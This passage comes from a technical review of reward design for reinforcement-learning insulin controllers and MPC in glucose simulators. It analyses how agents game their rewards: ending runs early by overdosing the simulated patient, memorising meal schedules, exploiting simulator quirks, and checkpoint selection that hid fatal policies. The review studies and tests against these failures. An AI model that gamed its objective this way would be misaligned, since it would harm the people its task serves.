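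where the entropy $H$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices over different doses, and $\alpha$ sets how much that variety is worth. This bonus keeps the agent experimenting during training. In tests the agent always gives its average dose, without the randomness.

The networks' only inputs are the last four hours of glucose and insulin data. Each of the 300 training rounds lasted 20 simulated days. Fox and colleagues trained three agents per patient from different random starting points, then tested each on 100 ten-day runs with new meals and sensor noise. Over 30 patients, that is 9,000 runs, or 90,000 simulated days, for each method.

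The table gives medians, except in the last column, which is the share of runs that ended in catastrophic failure.

| Controller | Meal information | Magni risk | In range (%) | Low (%) | High (%) | Failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 0.12 |
| Agent trained from scratch | No | 6.50 | 72.7 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 0.07 |
| Agent fine-tuned from another patient's | No | 6.83 | 71.9 | 1.0 | 26.6 | 0.22 |
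| Basal-bolus formula | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1 | 2.6 | 23.9 | 0.26 |
| PID with meal boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 18.7 | 0.00 |
| Agent with meal boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.00 |
| Agent that sees the simulator's internal state | Sees stomach contents | 3.58 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.01 |

Without meal information, the agent trained from scratch had a lower risk than PID, mainly because it caused fewer lows. Its time in range was only one percentage point higher, and it left glucose high slightly more often, a trade that lowers the Magni risk. It also responded to meals sooner, with insulin delivery peaking about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 for PID.

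The abstract makes a stronger claim, that total time in hypoglycaemia fell from 4,610 days to 6. The detailed results don't fit the 6-day figure. With meal boluses, glucose was low for at least 0.9% of the time in a quarter of the agent's runs, which alone adds up to about 200 days of low glucose.

Later controllers that work without meal announcements, such as Zhao and colleagues', have surpassed these results on time in range. Fox and colleagues' account of how their agents failed has held up better.

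### When ending the run pays

An agent whose reward is the negative of risk can get a higher total reward by ending the run early and avoiding further penalties. In Fox and colleagues' setup, a run ends early if glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, so the agent can get the highest total reward by killing the simulated patient.

Whether it is depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, living on at an average risk of $r$ per step costs

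$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t\, r = \frac{r}{1-0.99} = 100\,r$$

Suppose the agent instead crashes the patient quickly, with an overdose that takes glucose through 100, 70, 50 and 30 mg/dL, with half an hour at each level, and then below 10. The sensor reads no lower than 40, so the half hour at 30 counts as 40. The Magni risks (with the multiplier 3.35506) are 5.1, 22.3, 50.3 and 75.3, and their discounted sum over the 24 steps is about 780. The agent then does better by crashing the patient whenever $r$ is above 7.8.

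That threshold falls in the middle of the risks in the results table. An agent that matches PID's risk of 8.86 would gain reward by crashing, because keeping the patient alive incurs a total penalty of 886, while an agent with a risk of 6.50 would lose reward. The threshold also depends on how long the crash takes, rising from 4.2 for a one-hour crash to 13.3 for a four-hour crash. Early in training, an agent may leave glucose near 300 for long periods. Keeping the patient alive then incurs a penalty of about 2,700, so crashing yields much more reward. An agent that discovers this at that stage may never learn a better policy.

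Fox and colleagues make the stronger claim that ending the episode as quickly as possible maximises total reward. This is certainly true without discounting, because the agent loses 18,720 points over ten days at a risk of 6.50 but only about 920 in the two-hour crash. It is also true at a discount factor of 0.999, which several later glucose papers use, because the agent then loses 6,500 points by continuing at that risk. At 0.99, it depends on the patient and on how good the agent already is.

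Agents in other simulators can also learn to end a run early to avoid further penalties. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum penalized at every step can settle on a movement that does this. A small penalty for ending the run may not remove the incentive. In a toy example from *ROSARL* (2023), the best policy always goes to the unsafe state when the penalty for reaching it is 1 point, because this avoids the penalty for waiting elsewhere. Once the penalty for reaching the unsafe state exceeds 2 points, the best policy always stays safe.

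### How large the penalty should be

Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for ending the run early. On six patients, some of them hard to control, this cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%. The 4.2% is surprisingly low if killing the patient was the best strategy without the penalty. One explanation is that ending the run early increases total reward only when glucose control is mediocre. Another is that the procedure for choosing the final policy rejects the most dangerous candidates, so few are tested. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty prevents deaths, but it doesn't show that any agent had learned to seek them.

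*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows how to calculate a penalty large enough to make any unsafe action worth less than the worst possible safe future. Here, the worst sensor reading is 40 mg/dL, which has a risk of 75.3, so staying there forever gives a total discounted risk of 7,530. Discounting also reduces a penalty two hours away to 79% of its size, so a penalty of about 9,600 is enough if a crash takes no more than two hours. The penalty of 100,000 is about ten times as large.

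Fox and colleagues used another remedy when they fine-tuned agents that already worked. They dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward, so that the agent gains from each further step. An agent that ends the run gives up 100 points at every future step. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is equivalent to a single penalty of 10,000, which is very close to the calculated minimum. The change also made the total reward vary less between training runs.

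A larger penalty is not always safer, because large penalties can make the training signal noisier and the agent overly cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026). This may have happened with Adolescent#002, whose agents gave no insulin. Fox and colleagues blame the large gap between the penalty and ordinary rewards. The agents had failed to learn, since treatment would still have earned more reward. A glucose reading of 400 loses 50 points per step, far more than ordinary control does. Starting from another patient's policy, which already gave sensible doses, cut this patient's time in hyperglycaemia from 97% to 39%.

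Papers from 2026 differ widely in what they penalize. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train agents that recommend boluses and meals. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026) is about a pump that changes its dose only when glucose has changed by a certain amount. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, reuse Pan and colleagues' glucose rewards to test methods that write reward functions.

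| Work | Limits (mg/dL) | Ordinary reward per step | Charge for crossing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* | Below 10, above 600 | Up to 51 in range, negative outside | 10,000 |
| *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* | 39 or below | 10 × (100 − Kovatchev risk) | 15,000 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Below 10, above 600 | Predicted fall in risk, with small bonuses and charges | 2 for each step left in the run |
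| *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* | Below 10, above 600 | About 1 in range, 0 outside | None |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Patient's death | Negative risk or cost | 10,000,000,000,000 |

Penalties for ending a run early have to be judged against the ordinary rewards. The event-triggered design needs no penalty because ending early can only lose the agent points. Kwon and colleagues subtract two points for each remaining step, while an agent that does nothing loses only 0.005 points per step for each mg/dL above 180. Ending the run therefore loses more points than doing nothing unless glucose is above about 580 mg/dL.

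Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly use their rewards to rank runs, and any penalty that puts deaths last is enough for that. But their penalty of about ten trillion could cause trouble in training. Neural networks usually store numbers in a format that spaces values of that size about a million apart, so adding the ordinary risk of a whole run to the penalty doesn't change the stored total. An agent therefore couldn't use the total to tell a patient who died after good control from one who died after bad control.

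An experimenter has to repeat the calculation for every reward. A proxy measured in dollars may amount to only cents per step, and a penalty that suits the Magni risk would then be far larger than the proxy reward.

### How checkpoint selection hid failures

Training is unstable, and a policy that doses well after one round may kill the simulated patient after the next. Fox and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the policy, a checkpoint, after every round and ran it for ten validation days. The choice of checkpoint affected safety more than anything else they report. Almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure when they used the last checkpoint, and nearly a fifth did when they used the one with the lowest validation risk. The failure rate was 0.07% when they first discarded every checkpoint that had let glucose fall below 30 or rise above 1,000 mg/dL in validation, then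 chose the one with the lowest risk from the rest.

Most of the failing policies must have gone below 30 mg/dL in nearly every run, including the validation run, and the lowest-risk rule selected them anyway. If they had each failed at random in one run out of five, they would have passed a single validation run four times out of five. The filter would then hardly have helped, so bad luck in validation can't explain that last drop.

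One possible reason a policy that kills the patient had the lowest risk is that the score has the same flaw as the reward. A run that ends after two hours collects little total risk, and if the score divides that total by the planned ten days, the average is very low even though the patient died. Fox and colleagues don't describe how they scored validation runs that ended early. Whatever the explanation, a run that ends early should count as a failure before anyone computes an average.

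Checkpoint selection also needs care in an experiment with a proxy reward. If the experimenter picks the proxy-trained agent's checkpoint by proxy reward, but picks the true-reward agent's checkpoint by a rule that includes a safety filter, the filter alone could produce a large difference in simulated deaths.

### How many clean runs are enough

Fox and colleagues counted 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 runs of the fine-tuned agents. They found none in the first five test seeds for each agent, even though this smaller test covered more than 12 simulated years.

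Twelve years is only 450 runs of ten days. At a failure rate of 0.22%, 450 runs should contain one failure on average, and they will contain none about 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, $n$ clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above $3/n$. For 450 runs that is 0.67%, three times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.22% would take about 1,350 clean runs, and more if the failures cluster in a few patients, as they did here.

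When Fox and colleagues kept only the best of the three agents for each patient, the failure rate of agents trained from scratch fell from 0.07% to 0. The zero comes from 3,000 runs. At the old rate, that many runs would produce about two failures on average, and none about 12% of the time. The selection may well have helped, but the test is too small to be sure.

Short runs also miss failures. Three-day runs had 5 failures, compared with 20 in the ten-day runs. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that longer runs fail more often, which is true per run. But the failure rates per simulated day are almost the same, so the longer runs mostly gave failures more time to happen, and there is little sign here that the risk rose over the ten days.

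### Memorised meals and rescue snacks

An agent can also do well by learning things about the simulation that would not hold in a person. The clearest case involves the random seed for meals and sensor noise, which Fox and colleagues normally changed at every reset during training. When they trained agents for seven difficult patients without changing the seed, catastrophic failures on new test seeds rose from 0.15% of runs to 2.05%. One patient, adult#009, accounted for much of the increase. The agents had presumably learned to handle one particular sequence of meals and noise.

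Regular meals are a subtler case. For one virtual adult, Fox and colleagues removed the snacks, made every meal certain and the same size each day, and varied only the timing. When the standard deviation of meal times fell from ten hours to six minutes, the agent's median risk fell by 24%, from 8.33 to 6.36. The risk under PID control fell by 12%, from 9.66 to 8.53. PID cannot learn a schedule, so it must have improved because the task became easier, since regular meals rarely come close together. The agent's extra improvement probably comes from anticipating meals, but it is unclear from the description whether the agent was retrained on each schedule. Without retraining, it could not have learned the new times.

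An agent can reasonably learn to anticipate meals, because real people have habits. The behaviour is an artefact of the simulator when it depends on meals being more regular than any person's. Nobody eats exactly 54 grams of carbohydrate within a few minutes of 07:00 every day, and a bolus given in advance is dangerous if the person skips breakfast. Kwon and colleagues generate a new meal schedule for every episode, which prevents the agent from memorising one. But their agent also receives the size of the next scheduled meal and, within three hours of it, the time remaining. An ordinary pump has this information only if the user enters it.

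Most people eat to correct low glucose, but Fox and colleagues' virtual patients never do, so the researchers describe the catastrophic failures in their simulations as serious but manageable. An experiment on misspecified rewards that uses this simulation would therefore overstate how many patients an overdose would kill.

Adding rescue snacks makes the simulation more realistic but may create a new exploit. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the patient accepts any recommended meal when the sensor reads below 70, even if other rules would block it. A 15-gram snack directly reduces the agent's reward by about 0.02 points. An agent might learn to give too much insulin and then recommend snacks to treat the lows, which would keep average glucose down but make the patient miserable. Kwon and colleagues limit this risk with a penalty for predicted lows, a minimum interval between boluses and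 a ban on boluses below 70. They don't report this behaviour, so it is only a possibility.

An agent could also exploit the constant insulin sensitivity of the 2008 model. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may miss changes in a person's body over time, but they didn't test whether their agents depended on the absence of such changes. Kwon and colleagues' simulator allows such a test because it varies glucose production and insulin sensitivity over the day, adds random disturbances, and introduces errors of about 10% in meal sizes and 1% in insulin doses.

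### The interval between decisions

A simulated agent can usually change the dose at perfectly regular intervals. People and hospitals are less regular, and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measures the effect of training an agent on data in which this irregularity is hidden. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from existing records and can't try out doses. Researchers often sort such records into equal time slots, or bins, and average the values in each. The paper reviews 50 healthcare studies, 43 of which used data with altered timing.

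Binning records into time slots can make a cause appear to follow its effect. In records from 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, staff typically raised the infusion rate 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. If the reading and the change fall into the same four-hour slot, the usual method pairs the change with the readings from the slot before, so the high reading seems to follow the extra insulin. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs of high readings and rate increases, and wider slots made it more common.

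The researchers then used 30 simglucose patients to find out how much this matters. A moderately skilled agent stood in for the clinician, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers prepared several versions of its records as training data: unprocessed, filled in to look like a decision every ten minutes, and averaged over two or four hours. They trained three learning algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and tested the results on six patients not used in training.

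Every algorithm trained on data binned into four-hour slots did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on unprocessed data. The usual evaluation, which estimates an agent's performance from the records, did not detect this. On binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the agents achieved. The data used for these estimates contained the same distortion that had harmed the agents' training.

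The simulated clinician's intervals were random, while real staff check sooner when a patient is getting worse, so the exact losses may not carry over to hospital data. The experiment also doesn't show that an agent trained directly in simglucose exploits the simulator's regular clock. But it gives a good reason to check, because even agents trained on records with a decision every ten minutes did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes.

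### Symptoms and tests

*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple pair of tasks for detecting a bias towards short or long episodes. At every step the agent can continue or head for the exit, and every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. This test is easy to adapt to a glucose simulator. An experimenter can train an agent on a reward of −1 per step, whatever the glucose level. If the agent learns to end the episode early by killing the simulated patient, it can reach the exit, and the real reward has to guard against this. With +1 per step, the same agent should keep the patient alive.

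The last column separates what experiments have found from what is only plausible.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs get shorter as training reward rises | Ending the run pays | Compare the cost of a crash with $r/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the discount factor; train on −1 and +1 per step | Indirect: a penalty cut failures from 4.2% to 0.2% |
| No insulin although glucose stays high | The penalty swamps ordinary rewards | Run every patient without insulin for a full episode; retrain with a smaller penalty | Observed in adolescent#002 |
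| Low validation risk but many deaths in testing | The score favours runs that end early | Count early endings as failures, then select again | Deaths observed, cause inferred |
| Good results on training seeds only | The agent has memorised meals and noise | Test the same patient with new seeds | Observed |
| Insulin rises before an unannounced meal | The agent has learned the schedule | Move the meal by two hours, or skip it | Likely in one virtual adult |
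| Overdoses followed by snacks | Rescue eating makes lows cheap | Turn rescue eating off and rerun the same policy | Possible |
| Almost identical doses every day | Insulin sensitivity never changes | Vary sensitivity between meals and days | Possible |
| Long periods below 40 or above 400 mg/dL | The reward can't register anything beyond the sensor's range | Recalculate the score from true blood glucose | Possible |
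| Performance drops when decisions come late | The agent relies on a regular clock | Test with irregular intervals | Observed in offline learning |

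## Choosing a reference controller and reading its cost function

A risk score is hard to interpret without an ordinary controller's score on the same virtual patients. Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as hacking only if it earns less true reward than the reference policy, so almost any agent passes if the reference is poor enough. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) compares its controller with a simple meal-bolus rule that keeps virtual adults in range only 15% of the time, at an average glucose of 212 mg/dL. With that rule as the reference, an agent could leave a patient's glucose high for most of the day without counting as hacking.

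Controllers of the same type can perform very differently. The PID controller in the same paper leaves glucose below 70 mg/dL for 21.8% of the time, against a median of 2.0% for Fox and colleagues' PID. Different patients and meals may explain some of that gap, but tuning probably explains more. The first controller targets about 120 mg/dL, but glucose under it averages 98.5 mg/dL. A paper should therefore report the reference controller's settings and scores as well as its name.

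### Basal-bolus and PID control

The basal-bolus rule imitates careful treatment by hand. It is the clinical dose formula from the first section, which Fox and colleagues turn into a controller by adding two switches:

$$a_t = \text{bas} + \mathbf{1}[c_t > 0]\left(\frac{c_t}{CR} + \kappa_t\,\frac{b_t - b^*}{CF}\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the dose, $c_t$ the carbohydrate eaten at step $t$, $b_t$ the glucose reading and $b^*$ the target. The first switch allows a bolus only at meals, and the second, $\kappa_t$, is 0 within three hours of an earlier meal and 1 otherwise. The virtual adult from the first section needs 7.7 units for a 76-gram dinner. If the glucose reading is 170 mg/dL and the target is 120, the correction adds 1.4 units, so the bolus is 9.1 units. After a snack at 16:30, $\kappa_t$ would be 0 for the same dinner at 18:00, and the bolus would be only 7.7 units.

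The controller gives a correction dose only with a meal, so a patient whose glucose is high at three in the morning gets no extra insulin until breakfast. In other ways the rule makes human treatment look better than it is, because the simulated patient counts every gram of carbohydrate correctly and never forgets a bolus.

PID control needs no information about meals:

$$a_t = k_P\max(0,\,b_t-b^*) + k_I\sum_{j=0}^{t}(b_j-b^*) + k_D\,|b_t-b_{t-1}|$$

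The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change, and the gains $k_P$, $k_I$ and $k_D$ set their strength. (As printed, the last term drops the sign of the change, so with a positive gain a rapid fall would add as much insulin as a rapid rise. Standard PID control keeps the sign.)

The accumulated error helps explain why PID control tends to cause lows after meals. If glucose stays at 180 for two hours with a target of 120, the sum over 24 readings reaches 24 × 60 = 1,440. Only readings below the target can reduce it, so the controller is still adding insulin when glucose gets back to 120. Engineers usually limit the sum, a technique called anti-windup.

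Fox and colleagues tuned their PID controller's target and gains to minimize each patient's Magni risk, so it is hard to beat when Magni risk is also the true reward. They also built a hybrid in which the basal-bolus rule handles meals and PID sets the basal rate, much as some commercial systems do. The fair choice between the two depends on the agent's inputs, because an agent that has to infer meals from sensor readings is at a disadvantage against a rule that receives the carbohydrate count.

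### How model-predictive control chooses a dose

PID control reacts to what glucose has already done. Model-predictive control (MPC) adds a forecast, and at every step it

1. estimates the patient's present state from recent readings and doses;
2. uses a simple model to forecast glucose for any plan of future doses;
3. finds the plan with the lowest cost over the forecast;
4. gives the first dose of that plan, discards the rest, and starts again at the next step.

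Magni and colleagues replanned every 30 minutes and looked four hours ahead. Their cost, in the notation of the 2008 companion paper, is

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{7}\left[q\,(y^{*}-y_{k+i})^2 + r\,u_{k+i}^2\right] + q\,(y^{*}-y_{k+8})^2$$

Here $y^*$ is the target, $y_{k+i}$ is the forecast glucose $i$ steps ahead, and $u$ is insulin relative to the level that holds the patient steady. The weight $q$ sets the penalty on glucose errors, and $r$ sets the penalty on insulin. The final term penalizes the error at the end of the forecast. Only the ratio of $q$ to $r$ affects the plan, so Magni and colleagues fix $r$ at 1 and tune $q$.

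A single correction shows what the insulin weight does. Suppose glucose would stay at 190 mg/dL for eight hours without extra insulin, the target is 120, and each unit lowers glucose by 35.7. With $q = 1$, the controller minimises $(70 - 35.7u)^2 + r u^2$, which gives

$$u = \frac{35.7 \times 70}{35.7^2 + r}$$

The last column assumes that glucose is 120 for the other 16 hours of the day.

| Weight on insulin, $r$ | Extra insulin (units) | Glucose after correction (mg/dL) | Average over the day (mg/dL) |
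|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 125 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 151 | 130 |
| 6,500 | 0.32 | 179 | 140 |

The average rises because meals raise glucose far more often than anything lowers it. The same weight also makes the controller slower to cut insulin when glucose is low, so it would lower the average in a patient who was mostly below target.

Magni and colleagues multiplied $q$ by 0.8 for each of their 100 virtual patients, which has the same effect as raising $r$ by a quarter. The controller gave less insulin, and both the lowest and the highest glucose rose. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* varied a similar weight over a wider range. The virtual patients had a high risk of lows (an LBGI above 1.1) when the weight was below 0.125, and highs became the problem (an HBGI above 5) when it was above 1.25, ten times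 that value.

### How engineers repaired the cost by hand

In their 2007 trial, Magni and colleagues first gave all 100 patients the same $q$ of 0.003 and a target of 112 mg/dL. Tuning $q$ for each patient improved control considerably. The tuned MPC also kept glucose steadier than a tuned PID, and it coped better when meals differed from their announced size by up to 40%. It had the advantage of knowing about meals four hours ahead, and it started dosing before the patient ate. (In people, too, MPC has done better: *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* cites a head-to-head clinical trial that favoured it over PID.)

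The 2008 paper raised the target to 135 mg/dL. With correctly announced meals, no virtual patient's glucose fell below 90 mg/dL, although some had high peaks after eating. This result can't be attributed to the higher target alone, because the controller's forecasts also started from each patient's own basal values instead of the population average.

A squared distance from one target also penalizes errors too small to matter. Sensor noise can turn a true 110 mg/dL into a reading of 125, and the controller doses for the difference. Zone-MPC applies no penalty inside a range, usually 80 to 140 mg/dL, and penalizes only the squared distance beyond it. Readings of 130 and 150 get penalties of 400 and 1,600 with a target of 110, but 0 and 100 with the zone. Dassau, Harvey and colleagues, in *Design and Control of the Artifical Pancreas*, give unnecessary overcorrection as the reason for the change.

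Where the zone ends still matters. Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, narrowed it to 80–110 by day and 80–100 at night, and made correction boluses and dosing after meals more aggressive. Over 13 scenarios with ten virtual adults, time in the pregnancy range of 63 to 140 mg/dL rose from 70.6% to 80.8%. (The abstract puts time below that range at 3.5%, up from 0.5%. Its other two figures leave room for only 0.9%, so the 3.5 looks like a misprint.)

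Better sensors and individual patient models let Incremona, Messori and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Pancreas*, return to a single target. The zone was therefore partly a way to cope with poor information, and it isn't good evidence of a medical judgement that 139 is as good as 81.

The plain quadratic cost also treats highs and lows alike. Copp, Gondhalekar and Hespanha (2016) charged more for lows in the glucose term, and saw fewer of them in simulation. Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle (2020), in the patent *Velocity-weighting model predictive control of an artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes*, put the asymmetry in the insulin term instead. Writing $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, their cost is

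$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{9}\left[(80-G_k)_+^2 + Q(v_k)\,(G_k-140)_+^2\right] + \sum_{k=0}^{4}\left[R_+\,(u_k)_+^2 + R_-\,(-u_k)_+^2\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $G_k$ | Forecast glucose $k$ five-minute steps ahead | Forecast runs for 45 minutes |
| $u_k$ | Planned insulin above or below basal, in units per step | Plan runs for 25 minutes, then basal |
| $R_+$ | Weight on insulin above basal | 7,000 |
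| $R_-$ | Weight on insulin below basal | 100 |
| $v_k$ | Forecast rate of change of glucose | In mg/dL per minute |
| $Q(v_k)$ | Weight on high glucose, which depends on that rate | Between almost 0 and 1 |

Giving half a unit more than basal adds 1,750 points to the cost function, while giving half a unit less adds 25, so the controller can cut insulin readily but adds it slowly. For someone who uses 40 units a day and whose glucose is steady at 250 mg/dL, the controller adds about 0.11 units per step under the published forecast model. If $R_+$, the weight on insulin above basal, were also 100, the controller would compute an increase of more than 6 units at once. The protection against lows is in these insulin weights and can't be seen from the glucose terms alone, which add 400 points for either 60 or 160 mg/dL. Ozaslan and colleagues use nearly the same pair of insulin weights, 6,500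 and 100.

$Q$ repairs a fault that comes from the short forecast. Glucose can stay high for up to eight hours after a large unannounced meal. Partway down from the peak, it is still above 140 at the end of a 45-minute forecast, so an ordinary MPC keeps adding insulin even though earlier doses are already bringing glucose down. Gondhalekar and colleagues shrink the charge for high glucose when glucose is falling:

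$$Q(v) = \begin{cases}1 & v \ge 0\\ \tfrac12\left[(1-\varepsilon)\cos(\pi v) + 1 + \varepsilon\right] & -1 < v < 0\\ \varepsilon & v \le -1\end{cases}$$

with $\varepsilon$ at one millionth. A forecast of 220 costs 6,400 points if glucose is steady and 3,200 if it is falling by half a mg/dL per minute. Once it is falling by 1 or more, the charge all but disappears and the controller returns to the basal rate.

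The new cost was tested on 111 virtual patients after a 90-gram meal. In one patient, ordinary MPC caused hypoglycemia five and a half hours after the meal, and the new cost avoided it. On a grid that grades each patient from A to E by lowest and highest glucose, the new cost reduced the share of patients graded D or E from 23% to 13% when the meal was unannounced, and from 4% to 2% when it was announced. Peak glucose did not change, since $Q$ acts only once glucose is falling. Some patients took longer to return to the zone. The published figures come from runs without sensor noise.

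A velocity penalty has the opposite effect. It penalizes rising glucose, which makes the controller dose earlier. *Velocity-weighting & velocity-penalty MPC of an artificial pancreas* (2018), by the same three engineers, combines this penalty with velocity-weighting. *Adaptive Zone Model Predictive Control of Artificial Pancreas* makes the insulin weights depend on glucose and its velocity, which improved glucose control without adding lows. Licini (2026) shifts the target zone around exercise, which made exercise lows rarer and shorter in ten virtual adults.

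### Insulin-on-board limits and other goals outside the cost

Much of what these controllers achieve does not come from the cost at all. The most important constraint concerns insulin on board, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still active. It limits the dose above basal to

$$u \le \max\left(0,\ \frac{G - G_{\text{ref}}}{CF} - IOB\right)$$

where the fraction is the insulin needed to bring glucose down to the reference level $G_{\text{ref}}$. (The patent prints the subtraction the wrong way round, which would allow more insulin the more was already active. Ozaslan and colleagues print it correctly.)

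This limit would have stopped the naive controller from giving two extra units one hour after breakfast. At 190 mg/dL, with a reference level of 110 and a CF of 35.7, the patient needs 2.2 units. At least 3.6 units of the breakfast bolus are still under the skin, so the limit allows nothing above basal, whatever the cost function.

Constraints can hide preferences too. Gondhalekar and colleagues' controller estimates how much of its earlier insulin is still active by assuming that insulin lasts eight hours when glucose is 140 or below, but only two hours when it is above 300. High glucose doesn't make insulin wear off four times as fast. The two-hour assumption reflects a judgement about risk, because it lets the controller dose more aggressively against severe highs.

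Cost functions often exclude meals as well. The forecast model in Ozaslan and colleagues' controller has no meal term. A separate rule sets the meal bolus, reduces it if glucose is low, and caps any added correction at 2 units, so the cost function determines only the remaining insulin.

Fox and colleagues' agent has far less built in. Its output range caps each dose at roughly a meal bolus, and the agent must learn everything else, including not to stack doses, from the risk formula and the penalty for ending a run. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* gives some support for building such knowledge in. It compared its own controller with two that limit insulin on board and concluded that safety features against low blood glucose are necessary even when patients announce their meals.

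### Is MPC harder to misspecify?

MPC is easy to justify as the reference controller. Without its glucose terms, Gondhalekar and colleagues' cost function is minimized by delivering the basal rate all day. If a separate rule still gives the meal boluses, the patient ends up on something close to ordinary basal-bolus treatment. Basu and colleagues' reward subtracts $0.1\,a_t^2$, so the best policy without the glucose terms is to give no insulin.

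But that difference arises because the MPC cost measures insulin from the basal rate, while the reward measures it from zero. Suppose an engineer kept the weight of 7,000 but applied it to the whole dose. For a fasting patient who uses 40 units a day, half of it as basal, glucose in the published forecast model would then settle at about 188 mg/dL instead of 110. The constraints don't prevent this, because apart from ruling out negative doses, they only stop the controller from giving too much insulin.

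The short horizon makes this error worse. In the same model, one unit given now lowers glucose by about 2 mg/dL after 45 minutes, and by about 31 mg/dL at its strongest, nearly six hours after the dose. The controller therefore counts the full penalty for a dose but only a small part of its benefit. With a four-hour forecast and the same faulty cost function, glucose would settle within a few mg/dL of 140. These figures are rough because they come from a linear model. A short horizon limits how elaborate a plan can be, which should make a bad cost function harder to exploit over many hours, but it doesn't protect against one that favors using less insulin in the short term.

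The standard quadratic cost function caused low glucose after meals even with an insulin-on-board limit in force, and preventing these lows required changing the cost function. MPC is harder to misspecify toward overdosing, which is the faster danger, but not toward underdosing.

The stronger argument for MPC is that an engineer can inspect its mistakes. After an overdose, the forecast and the cost at that step show which term led to the dose, whereas a neural network policy provides no such record. But MPC depends on its forecast model roughly as an agent depends on its simulator. When Magni and colleagues added hard limits on forecast glucose, errors in the simplified model sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution. Licini, Santos and colleagues (2026) handle this by tightening the limits to leave a margin for uncertainty. Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto (2026), in *Application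 of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas*, note that limited computing power has kept practical MPC largely to linear models, which is one reason to try reinforcement learning.

No published experiment seems to test MPC and a learned agent with the same faulty goal on the same virtual patients. Such an experiment would take few resources to run.

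### Combining MPC with a learned policy

*Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* blends a zone-MPC with several learned policies. If the MPC proposes a dose $\mu_M$ and the learned policies average $\mu_L$, the hybrid gives

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_L\,\sigma_M^2 + \mu_M\,\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_L^2}$$

where $\sigma_L^2$ grows as the learned policies disagree and $\sigma_M^2$ is a fixed setting. Suppose the MPC proposes 0.2 units and the learned policies 0.6. With equal variances the patient gets 0.4 units, and if $\sigma_L^2$ is four times as large, 0.28. In the UVA/Padova simulator, the hybrid had more time in range and fewer lows than either the zone-MPC or a single learned policy.

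This protects a patient in situations the learned policies haven't encountered. It does much less against a wrong reward, because policies trained on the same wrong reward can agree, and the blend then follows them. The paper's own reward, as printed, gives −99 points at 54 mg/dL and 0 just below, so an agent would gain by letting a low get deeper. Dividing two coefficients by 100 makes the pieces of the function join, and the code presumably does this. Even then, the learned policies and the MPC have different objectives, because a step at 390 mg/dL earns half of the possible one point under the reward, while the MPC's cost keeps rising with glucose.

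Liu, Zhang and Zhou's controller, TSODE, learns which dose tends to earn the most reward, then uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next 30 minutes. If the forecast is too low or falls too fast, TSODE reduces or cancels the dose. With TSODE, the virtual adults averaged 83.8% of the time in range and 8.8% below 70 mg/dL. (The abstract gives 87.9% in range.) They averaged 77.6% and 21.8% with the paper's PID controller, and 75.9% and 23.1% with an MPC that used the same kind of learning.

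The improvement is large, but 8.8% is still more than two hours a day of low glucose, and the baselines are weak. Ozaslan and colleagues' unmodified zone-MPC left virtual adults below 63 mg/dL for 0.5% of the time, though with smaller meals and a stricter definition of low. TSODE was also tested with the same four meals at the same times every day and could dose ahead of them. Its filter, like the insulin-on-board limit, checks for overdoses, so neither would stop an agent that had learned from its reward to withhold insulin.

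## Training on health risk when the true reward is treatment cost

Pan and colleagues used insulin dosing to study whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They trained the agent to keep health risk low, then scored it on treatment cost. Larger neural networks kept the simulated patient healthier but at a higher total cost, and Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking. Many people would call it better treatment, so whether it is reward hacking depends on whether cost is the true goal.

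### The experiment and its result

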